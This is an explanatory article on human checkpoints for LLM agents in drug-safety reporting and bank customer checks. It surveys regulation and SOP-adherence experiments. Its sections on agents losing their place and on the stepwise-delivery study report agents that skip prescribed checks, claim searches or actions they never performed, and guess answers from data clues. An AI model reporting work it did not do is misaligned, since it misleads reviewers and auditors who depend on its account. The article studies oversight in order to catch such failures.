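# Human Checkpoints for LLM Agents in Regulated Workflows

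## Regulated workflows, LLM agents and human checkpoints

A human checkpoint is a point where a workflow stops, or where the system holds its output or sets aside a sample of it, so that a person can review the work. Some companies call it a gate. The idea is much older than AI. For example, a second pharmacist checks a prescription, and a second banker signs off a large payment. Checkpoints have become a design problem of their own because companies in drug safety, finance and other regulated fields are handing multi-step procedures to software built on large language models (LLMs), the text-producing AI systems behind chatbots. *From Theory to Practice* (Pfeiffer and Majlatow, 2025) describes an early project in which LLM agents combine free-text reports with structured medical knowledge to help experts monitor the safety of medicines. Whoever sets up such a system has to decide which parts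 of the work a person still reviews, when, and with which documents on the screen.

### Agents, traces and checkpoints

An agent is a system built on a large language model that plans steps and calls software tools to finish a task. It splits the task into smaller ones, looks things up, and uses what it finds to choose its next step. A language model without tools mostly answers in one go. In the narrative review *Large language models-powered agentic AI design and implementation in pharmacovigilance*, Venugopal considers this a weakness for drug safety work because there is no visible check on the result.

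It does so through tool calls, in which the model writes a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, such as a search of the company's safety database for women of about 70 who took a certain drug. Ordinary software runs the search and returns the result to the model. The trace is the record of the agent's steps, tool calls, inputs and outputs. A trace entry written by the software that ran a search is evidence that the search took place, whereas a sentence in the agent's final report that it "searched for duplicates and found none" is only text that the model produced.

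A standard operating procedure (SOP) is the approved, written description of how staff must do a piece of regulated work. Conventional software carries out an SOP by following fixed instructions, so if a programmer has put the duplicate search in the script, the search runs every time. Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Business Process Management*, call this automation and contrast it with autonomy, where an agent selects its actions within set limits. An autonomous agent runs the duplicate search if the model selects that step or the surrounding software forces it.

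How closely an agent can follow a procedure depends partly on its process awareness, meaning its access to and use of an explicit description of the process: the steps, their order, the agent's current place among them, and what it may do next. Calvanese and colleagues define the term more strictly, as an assurance that the agent's workings conform to the process. The weaker sense is more useful to a designer, because an agent can have the whole SOP available and still depart from it.

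A reviewer examines the agent's work at a checkpoint and can approve, correct or reject it. Escalation means sending a case or a proposed action to a person instead of letting the agent proceed. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person takes part in each decision before it takes effect, as when a physician approves every report before it leaves the company. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the system decides and a person monitors it or checks results, as when the agent sends routine reports itself and a supervisor reads fifty of them on Friday. Many workflows mix the two. The terms describe only when a person is involved and what authority they have, so a reviewer who approves two hundred reports a day without opening a source document is still formally in the loop.

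### What makes a workflow regulated

Most office work has procedures, but in regulated work an outside authority can demand to see them, along with proof that staff followed them. Pharmacovigilance, the detection, assessment and prevention of harm from medicines in use, is a good example because its rules are detailed and public. *Guidelines on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2025), from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), give a slightly wider definition from the World Health Organization. EMA coordinates pharmacovigilance among the European Union's national regulators, and the companies that hold the authorisations to sell medicines do much of the daily work.

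The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 520/2012* (2012) sets out the basic duties of those companies. A company must document its system in policies and procedures. It must have a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance, with duties defined in a job description and enough authority to influence how the system performs. It must submit accurate, verifiable data on adverse reactions within legal time limits. Its records must show when and how it reached decisions on safety concerns, and it must keep the data on each medicine while the authorisation lasts and for at least ten years afterwards. Auditors not involved in the work examine the system at regular intervals.

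An amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025), has applied almost in full since 12 February 2026. It specifies that a company's audits must check whether its activities follow its own policies, processes and procedures. Companies must also record any major or critical deviation from the procedures, its impact and how it is managed in the file that describes their pharmacovigilance system, and keep the record there until they have resolved the deviation.

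A correct answer can therefore still be a breach. Suppose an agent correctly states that a report has no duplicate in the database, but never ran the search. An auditor checking for conformity would find a prescribed step missing. An ungrounded answer is a correct final answer produced without carrying out the prescribed steps, and process adherence is the extent to which a run did carry them out. The missing search is a practical worry as well as a legal one, since the company has no reason to expect the agent to be right the next time it reports no duplicate without searching.

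### One adverse reaction report, from intake to submission

The following case is invented, but the rules that apply to it are real. A company sells a tablet for high blood pressure. On 2 March a woman phones a helpline that a contractor runs for the company. She looks after her 71-year-old mother, who went into hospital when her skin turned yellow, three weeks after starting the tablets. She mentions that her mother also takes a lot of paracetamol for her back. On 9 March a hospital doctor emails the company's safety department about the same patient, with laboratory results and a diagnosis of acute liver failure.

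The company has to turn this into an individual case safety report (ICSR), the structured report of one patient's suspected adverse reaction to a medicine. EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) sets the standard for doing so. ICH is the international council through which regulators and industry agree common rules. According to EMA's *EU implementation strategy of ICH E2D(R1) Guideline* (2026), the guideline took effect in the EU on 18 March 2026, with a transition period that ended on 18 September. Companies in the EU follow Module VI of the good practice guidelines for matters that the guideline leaves to regional rules. The same text is final guidance in the United States, according to FDA's *E2D(R1) Post-Approval Safety Data*.

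**Intake.** Staff or an agent records what the reporter said. Under EMA's guideline, they keep the reporter's own words, avoid inferences, and label any assessment by the company as the company's. They also record how the information arrived. An unprompted call from the daughter is a spontaneous report, while a report from a patient support programme, where the company has set up two-way contact with patients, is solicited. This difference affects later steps.

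**Validity.** A case qualifies as an ICSR only if it meets four minimum criteria:

- at least one adverse reaction (or, where regional rules require it, another reportable observation such as an overdose)
- at least one suspect medicine
- an identifiable patient
- at least one identifiable reporter

"Identifiable" means that there is enough information to show that a real person exists. For the patient, an age or sex is enough, even without a name. A statement that "twenty patients experienced" a reaction does not qualify, and neither does a social media username by itself. The daughter's call meets all four criteria. When a report does not, the company has to try to obtain the missing information.

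That determines the deadline, which is counted from "day zero", the day when anyone working for the company, including a contractor, has enough information to see that the case meets the criteria. Day zero is therefore 2 March, although the safety department did not hear about the case until a week later.

**Duplicate search.** Two people have now reported the same event, which the guideline lists as a common cause of duplicates. Duplicates distort the statistics that regulators use to spot new risks. The search looks for similarities, and it has to allow for a daughter and a doctor describing the same illness differently. If it finds a match and the company has already submitted a first report, the doctor's findings in the email belong in a follow-up report with its own day zero, 9 March.

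In **medical coding**, someone translates phrases such as "her skin turned yellow" and "acute liver failure" into terms from MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, so that databases can group similar events. The record keeps the reporter's own words beside the codes.

A reaction is serious if it causes death, threatens life, leads to or prolongs a hospital stay, causes lasting disability, or is a birth defect. Medical judgement may also classify other medically important events as serious. "Life-threatening" means that the patient was at risk of death at the time; a reaction that might have killed the patient had it been worse does not count as life-threatening. In this case, the mother's hospital stay makes the reaction serious.

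A reaction is unexpected if the product labelling does not include it, or if its nature, severity or specificity does not match the labelling. For example, if the label for these tablets lists raised liver enzymes, liver failure is unexpected because it is much more severe. If the company is in doubt, it must treat the reaction as unexpected.

The guideline sets a limit of 15 calendar days after day zero for reporting reactions that are both serious and unexpected, and leaves serious expected ones to regional rules. In the EU, Article 107 of *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), as amended, requires companies to report all serious suspected reactions, expected or not, within 15 days of learning of them, and non-serious ones that occur in the EU within 90 days. The first report on the mother is therefore due by 17 March whether or not the reaction counts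 as expected, though that may still matter in other countries where the company sells the drug. Anyone who builds these limits into software should check the current text first, because EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation* gives 2026 as the expected year for new legislation to enter into force, with a transition until 2028.

**Causality.** For reporting purposes, a spontaneous report implies a suspected causal link, so the company cannot drop this case just because its physician doubts that the tablets caused the event. A solicited report needs a causality assessment, and the company submits it only if the reporter or the company sees a reasonable possibility that the medicine caused the event. The medical review has to consider other causes for both kinds of report. Paracetamol is an obvious one here, since too much of it can destroy the liver.

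The ICSR includes a narrative, a written account of the case that a reader can follow without other documents. It should mention the paracetamol and cover the patient's history, treatment, illness, test results and outcome, preferably in the order the patient experienced them.

**Quality control and submission.** The company checks the codes, dates and narrative a second time against the source documents. It then submits the report to EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected adverse reactions, in the electronic format E2B(R3), which has been mandatory since 30 June 2022 (EMA, *Electronic reporting to EudraVigilance*, 2026). If an internal check finds a mistake after submission, the company sends an amendment, but the correction does not reset day zero.

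### A corporate customer at a bank

Banks have a comparable procedure for new business customers, the know-your-business check. Before opening an account, the bank confirms that the company exists, finds out what it does, and identifies the people who own or control it. It screens the company and those people against sanctions lists, looks for signs of crime or corruption, assigns a risk rating, and keeps the evidence for its regulator. It refers difficult cases to a compliance officer.

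A foreign holding company might own 50 per cent of a kitchen equipment importer, with three siblings sharing the other half equally. No individual directly holds as much as 25 per cent, a common threshold at which a bank must identify an owner. But one man owns 60 per cent of the holding company, so he indirectly owns 30 per cent of the importer (0.6 × 50). An agent that stops at the first layer of the register will produce a file that looks complete but omits him.

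The bank has more freedom to wait than the drug company, which affects where checkpoints should go. The drug company has to report within a fixed time, even if it has little information. The bank can usually keep the account closed while it asks for more documents, so waiting for a reviewer mainly costs money and tries the customer's patience.

### Four kinds of error

A reviewer in either workflow may face four kinds of error, which differ mostly in what the reviewer needs to see to find them. A wrong fact is a statement in the output that contradicts its source. A skipped step is a prescribed action that the agent did not carry out. An omission that leaves no mark occurs when the output lacks relevant information that the agent had or should have found, and nothing in the output shows that it is missing. A wrong assumption behind a plausible result occurs when the agent has its facts right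 and has done the steps, but has reasoned from a false premise.

| Kind of error | Adverse reaction report | Business check | What the reviewer needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong fact | The patient's age appears as 17 | The holding company's share appears as 5% | The source document beside the output |
| Skipped step | "No duplicates found", but no search took place | The agent never screened one sibling against the sanctions lists | The trace |
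| Omission that leaves no mark | The narrative leaves out the paracetamol | The summary leaves out a news story about a fraud inquiry | The source material, read for what the output lacks |
| Wrong assumption | The first report's due date is 24 March, because the agent took the clock to start when the safety department got the email | The file names no owner above 25%, because the agent took only direct holdings to count | The rule, and the premise from which the agent worked |

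The boundaries are not sharp. If the agent skips the duplicate search, it may miss the daughter's call and so arrive at 24 March without misunderstanding the rule. The agent could also omit the paracetamol because it judged it irrelevant, which is an assumption too.

Still, these kinds of error need different checks. A reviewer who has only the finished narrative can catch an incorrect age of 17 if it conflicts with something else in the text, but has no cue that paracetamol is missing. Skipped steps sometimes don't affect the answer, so a company that tests its agent by comparing final answers with correct ones will count those runs as successes.

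## What regulators ask of the human reviewer

Regulators have written a lot about human oversight of AI, but as of December 2026 little of it binds the companies that run workflows like the two above. Drug safety has a consensus report and a short list of principles. The text for medicines manufacturing was still a draft in November. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight, but this duty applies only from December 2027 and probably does not cover most adverse reaction reports or checks on business customers.

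### The CIOMS report on drug safety

CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) gives the most detailed account of the reviewer's job in drug safety. CIOMS, the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, brings regulators, companies and academics together in working groups, and its reports have shaped adverse reaction reporting since the 1980s. The 2025 report, published on 4 December, is not binding, but EMA (2026) described it to industry in February as an important foundation for future regulatory guidance.

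CIOMS starts from the existing rules, which apply to a pharmacovigilance system whether or not it contains AI. It states that "some level of human oversight is always required", but the same sentence lets a company run a process with nobody in or on the loop if a risk assessment supports this and other safeguards are in place. These two positions are consistent if oversight includes human-in-command, a form CIOMS takes from the European Commission's ethics guidelines. Under human-in-command, people keep the authority to decide when and how the company uses the system, to override it, or not to use it at all. On this reading, a safety department could let an agent code routine reports without a reviewer, but somebody must have made that decision, recorded the reasons, and be able to reverse it.

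How much review a process needs depends on the harm that an undetected mistake could do. CIOMS describes a method from FDA draft guidance that rates this risk on two scales. Model influence is how far a decision rests on the model's output rather than on other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad a wrong decision would be. The risk rises with either. FDA wrote the method for models that support regulatory decisions about a medicine, but a company can easily apply it to case processing. In the case of the woman with liver failure, an agent that proposes a MedDRA code, which a coder then compares with the doctor's email, has little influence. An agent that alone decides whether the case is serious has a great deal of influence, and a mistake would matter more, because the company would work to the later deadline for non-serious reports.

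CIOMS would put a person fully in control of the final output where the AI alone performs worse than people, where cases are complex or ambiguous, or where the risk is unacceptably high. In other cases, it expects review to change over time. A company might start with people reviewing a high percentage of cases, then reduce the frequency, sample size or depth of the checks as results build confidence, using indicators it set in advance. It should also be ready to increase review again. For example, if an agent misses signs of seriousness, reviewers could read every case it classified as non-serious until the company has understood and fixed the problem. After any change to the system, reviewers should focus on samples affected by the change.

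CIOMS acknowledges that human review by itself does not guarantee accurate output. Language models can produce false statements that are coherent and convincing. Reviewers may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, or to miss what the machine failed to flag. CIOMS also warns that an expert may reject a correct output because it is unexpected. People miss very rare errors more often than frequent ones, so the reviewer's task gets harder when an agent improves from one error in twenty reports to one in five hundred.

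The proposed remedies for automation bias are less developed than the descriptions of the problem. CIOMS recommends teaching staff how the system works and where it is known to be weak, as well as how to operate it. To counter automation bias, it suggests, for example, showing reviewers simulated false positives during training. A false positive here might be an adverse reaction that the source document never mentions. This exercise is useful but covers only one kind of error, and a reviewer who does well at it could still fail to notice that a narrative leaves out the paracetamol.

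Where an AI system supports a human decision, CIOMS wants companies to test the person and the system together, though it acknowledges that drug safety has little experience of such studies. The studies have to allow for differences in skill between reviewers, and the participants should have the same qualifications as the people who will do the job. The test material can also be a problem. Experts asked to find historical safety signals, for instance, already know which ones turned out to be real. CIOMS suggests that, besides measuring accuracy, companies might ask whether reviewers can readily spot errors in the results and whether the combined process does better than a fully manual one. It gives no figure for how many errors reviewers should find.

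### The EMA and FDA principles, and EMA's planned guidance

In January 2026 EMA and FDA jointly issued ten short principles. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) covers AI that generates or analyses evidence at any stage of a medicine's life, including after it goes on sale. Under the second principle, oversight should be proportionate to the use and its risk. Under the eighth, which is more demanding, companies should "evaluate the complete system including human-AI interactions", so a company that can report only its agent's accuracy has assessed just one component. The principle does not specify a method or an acceptable result. Bleifer (2026) notes in *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* that the document is not formal industry guidance but signals where both regulators are heading.

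EMA is preparing more specific guidance for drug safety, in the form of questions and answers on AI in pharmacovigilance, with its Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee. EMA (2026) reported in June that it had opened a survey of interested parties in May and expected to consult on a draft in spring 2027. It chose the question-and-answer format so that it could add questions as new cases came up. Industry representatives asked EMA to cover topics including human oversight and what inspectors will expect to see, and regulators replied that these priorities matched the survey well.

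The legal standing of the answers is unsettled. They will contribute to guidance under the Biotech Act, a proposed EU law that would require EMA to write guidance on AI for several stages of a medicine's life. Until that guidance is issued, a company that sets up an agent for case processing has to work out for itself what evidence about its reviewers an inspector would accept.

### Manufacturing and draft Annex 22

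The EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP) covers the standards for making medicines consistently and to the right quality. The proposed Annex 22 would be the guide's first annex on AI. The binding duties come from EU legislation, and the guide explains how to meet them, according to IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026). Annex 22 would not apply to adverse reaction reports, but the draft is still relevant because it treats the reviewer's performance as something a company has to monitor.

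The European Commission and an international body of inspectorates consulted on the draft from July to October 2025. The draft defines critical uses of AI as those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that are static, meaning they do not keep learning while in use, and deterministic, meaning they always return the same output for the same input, in these uses. Language models are usually not deterministic, and the draft explicitly excludes them from critical uses. They may do other work if qualified people take responsibility for checking that the outputs suit the purpose. Under such a rule, an agent could not decide whether a batch of tablets is fit for sale, but it might draft the agenda for the meeting where people make that decision.

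That ban may not remain in the final annex. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, and many respondents argued that the annex should consider how critical a use is rather than prohibit particular technologies outright, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations*. EMA arranged a workshop with outside experts for 30 June and 1 July 2026 and was by then reassessing the exclusion, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. In February EMA had expected a final document by the end of the year. The inspectors' work plan has the more modest target of giving the Commission a final text in the last quarter, as Scilife notes. On 4 November the annex was still a consultation draft.

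That date comes from Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. Its author, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari, picks out two clauses on the reviewer. Clause 3.3 covers models that a company has tested less thoroughly because they inform a human decision. The company must then describe the operator's responsibility as part of the intended use, and monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". Clause 10.5 adds record-keeping, and may require people to review every output if the use is critical enough or the testing was light. As Bhandari reads it, the company may test the model less, but in return the reviewer becomes a documented and monitored part of the process. In his experience the requirements for the reviewer are harder to meet, since most teams know much more about testing software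 than about showing that a person reviews consistently.

The draft also requires the acceptance criteria for a model to be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces, so the company has to measure how well people do the job before introducing the AI. It suggests that the system could label low-confidence results "undecided" and send them to a person.

Manufacturers already have a precedent for monitoring reviewers. Under Annex 1 of the same guide, on sterile products, operators who inspect filled containers for particles and cracks should requalify at least once a year on samples from a library of known defects. Draft Annex 22 does not spell out an equivalent for people who review AI output, but its phrase "like any other manual process" could reasonably imply one.

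Even a reviewer who passes such a test can miss errors that show up only across many cases. Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool classified production incidents by risk, with the quality team approving each classification. Each one looked reasonable, but when the company compared several months of results by site, it found that the tool had rated every incident at one site medium or low, including some that should have been high. The tool had learned from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging, and the tool gave low scores to incidents described without familiar words such as "sterile". This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, but the mechanism is plausible, and reading each item more carefully would probably not have exposed the error. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it was not trained on.

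### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies across industries and sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops such a system, to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider builds them in or specifies them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A bank that develops an agent and puts it into use under its own name is both provider and deployer.

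The people who oversee the system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
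- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 requires the deployer to give the task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A junior reviewer who can comment on an agent's decision but not overturn it would lack the necessary authority. Article 14 sets a minimum number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for public authorities.

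Laws rarely mention automation bias. This article does, but the duty it creates is fairly weak. Reviewers must be able to remain aware of the bias, and a provider might argue that a warning in the manual and an hour of training are enough. The word "effectively" in the article's first paragraph suggests a stronger duty, since a reviewer who misses most errors is not overseeing effectively, but the article contains no test for deciding which reading is right.

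It also does not apply yet. The original date for most high-risk systems was August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was that legislators wanted companies to have technical standards first, to help them turn the legal requirements into concrete processes. Those standards may eventually give more detail on how to demonstrate effective oversight.

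Many regulated workflows will stay outside Article 14 even then. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, does not mention pharmacovigilance. Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles for Good AI* (2026) argues that most uses of AI in the life of a medicine will escape the high-risk rules. CIOMS is more cautious and recommends a case-by-case assessment, with legal advice where appropriate. In finance, the list includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud, and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals' life and health insurance. It does not include checks on companies opening accounts. The same bank could therefore have to provide Article 14 oversight for an agent that assesses a plumber's application for a personal loan, but not for the one that examined the kitchen equipment importer.

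### Anti-money-laundering rules and customer checks

The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2024/1624, matters more for the importer. It applies to banks from 10 July 2027. Article 76 lets banks make decisions by automated means, including AI, on certain conditions. One condition is "meaningful human intervention" in any decision to accept, refuse or keep a customer, or to change how thoroughly the bank checks that customer. The intervention is meant to ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate. The customer may also obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except where the bank has reported a suspicion to the authorities.

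So an agent could search the registers, trace the owners and draft the file, but a person would have to intervene before the bank opened the account. The stated purpose helps somewhat to interpret "meaningful". If a compliance officer sees only the agent's summary, and the summary omits the importer's indirect owner, the officer lacks the information to make the decision accurately. The article does not specify what the officer must see or how long the review should take.

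Singapore's approach is supervisory guidance. In November 2025 its bank supervisor, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, consulted on AI risk management guidelines that would apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and AI agents. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI uses, rate how material each one is, and apply controls in proportion, including human oversight, testing and monitoring. Because the proposal covers every use of AI in finance, a bank would have to work out for itself what it means for sanctions screening or for tracing owners. The bank should start from whatever version the authority has since adopted.

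### How to show that a reviewer finds errors

A company in the EU that wants to know what evidence it needs about its reviewers will find the following.

| Text | Force | Status in December 2026 | What it requires or recommends as evidence about reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIOMS report | Not binding | Final | Tests of person and AI together, with no measure or target |
| EMA and FDA principles | Not binding | Final | An assessment that includes human-AI interaction, with no method |
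| EMA's questions and answers | Unsettled | Draft expected in spring 2027 | Nothing yet |
| Annex 22 (manufacturing) | Guidance | Draft under revision | Monitoring of the operator's consistency, with records, where the company has tested the model less |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Law, for high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Effective oversight, with no test of it |
| Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, Article 76 | Law | Applies from July 2027 | "Meaningful" intervention, which the article does not define |

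Only the draft annex treats the reviewer's performance as something to monitor routinely. Even there, the criterion is consistency, which doesn't measure whether a reviewer finds errors, since one who approves everything is perfectly consistent.

One reason regulators stop at principles is that detailed rules can date quickly. CIOMS judged that the field was moving too fast for a prescriptive document to stay current. Its working group first met in May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT, and later restructured its draft around guiding principles, as slides from EMA show. Similarly, EMA was reconsidering the ban in draft Annex 22 within a year of publishing it.

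When industry associations asked for templates, checklists and worked examples in February, EMA and the national regulators answered that companies remain responsible for compliant practice. They said that guidance can indicate possible approaches, but that very detailed rules may not be feasible because so much depends on context. They also wanted to avoid administrative burdens that would hold back responsible innovation. Another drawback, which they did not mention, is that a company can complete a checklist without finding out whether its reviewers catch anything.

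These arguments are strong against rules about particular technologies but weaker against a requirement to measure reviewers. A company can plant known errors in a set of cases and count how many the reviewer detects, using much the same method whichever model produced the cases. Under the sterile products annex, vial inspectors do something similar every year. A fixed pass mark would be harder to defend, because missing a misspelt street name is less serious than missing a possible cause of liver failure, and a company could reach any required percentage by planting obvious errors. But a regulator could require companies to measure reviewers and explain how they chose the errors, without setting a minimum score.

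## Why an agent given only instructions may not follow the procedure

The simplest way to give an agent a procedure is to put the whole SOP in its prompt, the text the model receives at the start of a run, along with a list of the tools it may call. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, agents given every instruction they needed in this way often skipped some of them, even on runs where they got the right answer. Nearly all of these experiments used simulated tools and customers, so a company's own error rate could be much higher or lower than the percentages below.

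### How an agent loses its place

An agent works in turns. On each turn, the surrounding software sends the model a record containing the SOP, the case, and the agent's earlier tool calls with their results. The model then writes either a tool call or a final answer. If it writes a tool call, the software adds the result to the record before the next turn. A final answer ends the run.

On every turn, the model has to work out from the text which steps it has finished, which one comes next, which branch of the procedure applies to the case, and which tool to call with what inputs. A conventional script keeps track of its own position, but when an agent has only instructions, nothing outside the model does this. The model can consult the record of its earlier tool calls, but the software does not check that record against the procedure, and it accepts a final answer whenever the model gives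 one. The next run starts again from the same text, and the model may interpret it differently.

The skipped duplicate search from the earlier example can arise in this way. The daughter's phone call gives the model enough information to write a narrative, choose codes and classify the reaction as serious, so it can go straight from the call to the final report. It may add "no duplicates found" because such reports usually contain that sentence, and the run will end normally.

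Researchers have observed several versions of this failure. In *SOP-Maze*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested language models on business procedures from the Chinese company Meituan. In long procedures, the models often skipped intermediate steps. The reasoning that some models wrote out showed that they had misread the conversation as already meeting the conditions for a later step. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 as an airline's customer service agent. After the customer confirmed a change, GPT-5 sometimes said it would make the change but never issued the tool call.

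An agent can also score better by ignoring the SOP than by following it. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) describes a warehouse procedure that requires the agent to validate a barcode with a tool and then act on the result. With the whole SOP in its prompt, DeepSeek V3.2 instead inferred the answer from a column named "barcode_match" in the task data, and was right 57% of the time. When the same model received the procedure one step at a time and followed it faithfully, it was right only 45% of the time, because the simulated tool was faulty and contradicted the official answers in 62 of 150 cases. Schabert and Peters left this procedure out of their main results.

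### The same procedure, whole or one step at a time

In their main experiment, Schabert and Peters tested what happens when something outside the model tracks which step the agent is on. They used 13 procedures from *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025), a collection of business procedures with simulated tools and known correct answers. These included classifying dangerous goods, registering patients and checking business customers. The researchers rewrote each procedure in more exact language and then gave it to the agent in one of two ways.

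In the whole-prompt condition, the agent received the full SOP at the start and worked through it alone. In the stepwise condition, a server released each step after the agent had carried out the previous one and reported an output. The server used the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools. The SOP text was the same in both conditions, but the agent in the stepwise condition could not see later steps in advance.

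The study tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Ministral 3 8B is small, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 5 are large, and Schabert and Peters class Kimi K2.5 as a frontier model. Each model attempted each task once per condition, for a total of 15,475 runs in July and August 2026.

They scored the runs on three measures. Process adherence is the share of runs that were adherent, meaning the agent called at least half of the tools the task required. Grounded success is the share of all runs that were both adherent and correct. A correct answer from a non-adherent run is an ungrounded success, so raw accuracy is the sum of grounded and ungrounded successes. Path consistency measures the agent's predictability as the share of a procedure's adherent runs that followed the most common sequence of tool calls.

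The main results cover 12 of the 13 procedures. They exclude the one on video annotation because it branches too widely for the adherence measure to work.

| Model | Adherence, whole → stepwise | Path consistency | Grounded success | Change in raw accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 53% → 58% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 points (within noise) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 65% → 78% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 points |
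| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 70% → 77% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 74% → 79% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 points |

Adherence rose for every model, and ungrounded answers fell from 2.1–4.5% of all runs to 0.2–0.3%. Those averages are low, but the problem was severe in one procedure.

The procedure was a know-your-business check, like the one the bank ran on the kitchen equipment importer in the earlier example. With the whole SOP in the prompt, 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers were ungrounded. Kimi, the most capable of the four models, gave 71 correct answers out of 90, and 34 of them were ungrounded. Schabert and Peters say these runs used none of the prescribed verification tools, though their measure would also count a run that used a few. Delivering the SOP step by step cut the ungrounded share to 8% for Ministral and to zero for the others.

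Stepwise delivery also cut the number of correct answers. Kimi went from 71 to 54, but all 54 were grounded, compared with 37 before. DeepSeek went from 73 to 35, and its grounded answers barely changed (37 before, 35 after). Stepwise delivery removed DeepSeek's lucky or well-informed guesses without replacing them with properly worked answers. An auditor who opened the 73 files that DeepSeek got right with the whole prompt would find that about half lacked most of the prescribed checks. If the bank counted only correct answers, it would miss this and conclude that the whole prompt was twice as good for DeepSeek.

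Across all 12 procedures, the small model, Ministral, benefited most, gaining 6.5 points of grounded success. About two-thirds of that gain came from answers that would have been correct anyway but were now reached by following the procedure. The other models lost a little raw accuracy and gained no significant grounded success. The stepwise runs also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much, because the software resent the growing conversation to the model at each step.

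The results behind these averages varied widely between procedures. DeepSeek's grounded success rose from 9% to 68% on a procedure for detecting spoofed traffic, while GLM's fell from 84% to 53% on a branching procedure for classifying videos. The gains were largest where the models had been ignoring much of the SOP, and the losses were concentrated in decision trees. Schabert and Peters attribute those losses to the agent's inability to look ahead. Knowing where each branch leads may help an agent choose between them at an early step.

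Stepwise delivery improved predictability less than adherence. With the whole SOP, Ministral used an average of 20 different sequences of tool calls per procedure, and 44 on one of them, so a supervisor who had watched 40 runs could still have seen a new sequence in the next. On the dangerous goods procedure, stepwise delivery reduced GLM from six sequences to one. But the gain in path consistency was statistically clear only for DeepSeek and GLM, and Ministral's number of sequences rose. Some variation is legitimate, since two customer complaints may require different branches of the procedure.

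### More exact wording

A company might try to solve the problem by writing a better SOP. Schabert and Peters tested this approach in a side study using DeepSeek V3.2 and several versions of the same procedures.

| How the agent received the SOP | Raw accuracy | Grounded success | Ungrounded share of correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original wording, whole | 60.8% | 60.6% | 0.3% |
| Original wording plus a list of tools, whole | 61.5% | 61.2% | 0.4% |
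| More exact wording, whole | 82.6% | 78.4% | 5.1% |
| More exact wording, stepwise | 78.0% | 77.8% | 0.2% |

The rewritten SOPs use the keywords of RFC 2119, an internet standards document that gives fixed meanings to words such as MUST, SHOULD and MAY. Adding the keywords alone had a negligible effect in early trials. The effective version also named the tool and inputs for each step, stated the thresholds for each decision, and explained what to do in unusual cases. For example, it replaced "Calculate the safety score" with an order to call a particular tool.

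This rewriting raised raw accuracy by almost 22 points, but the share of correct answers that were ungrounded rose from almost zero to about one in twenty. Schabert and Peters explain that the more explicit SOP let the model infer answers without calling the tools. For instance, if a procedure states that a score above a threshold means "reject", a model can guess the result in an obviously bad case without calculating the score.

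The rewriting was still worthwhile, since most of the added accuracy was grounded, but it makes accuracy a worse guide to whether the agent followed the procedure. A company that rewrites its SOP and sees scores jump should check the traces before concluding that the agent now follows the SOP.

### How much the experiment proves

The experiment is large, and both conditions use the same SOP text, so differences in the text can't confound the main comparison. But the experiment has several weaknesses that matter to anyone relying on it.

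The experiment used mocked tools, which returned stored results. Real registers and databases time out, limit requests and change their formats, and the experiment does not show how either version of the agent would handle these problems. Mocked tasks may also make guessing easier. In the warehouse procedure, the input data contained a clue to the answer. An agent looking for the owners of a real holding company may have no such clue, and would then have to use the register or give an answer that is probably wrong.

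The adherence measure is lenient. If a procedure prescribes eight tools, a run that calls four of them passes, even if it skips the sanctions screening. The measure checks only the names of the tools, not the order of the calls, the inputs, or whether the agent used the results. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, the improvement reversed for two of the four models. Adherence under stepwise delivery fell from 87% to 84% for GLM and from 89% to 83% for Kimi.
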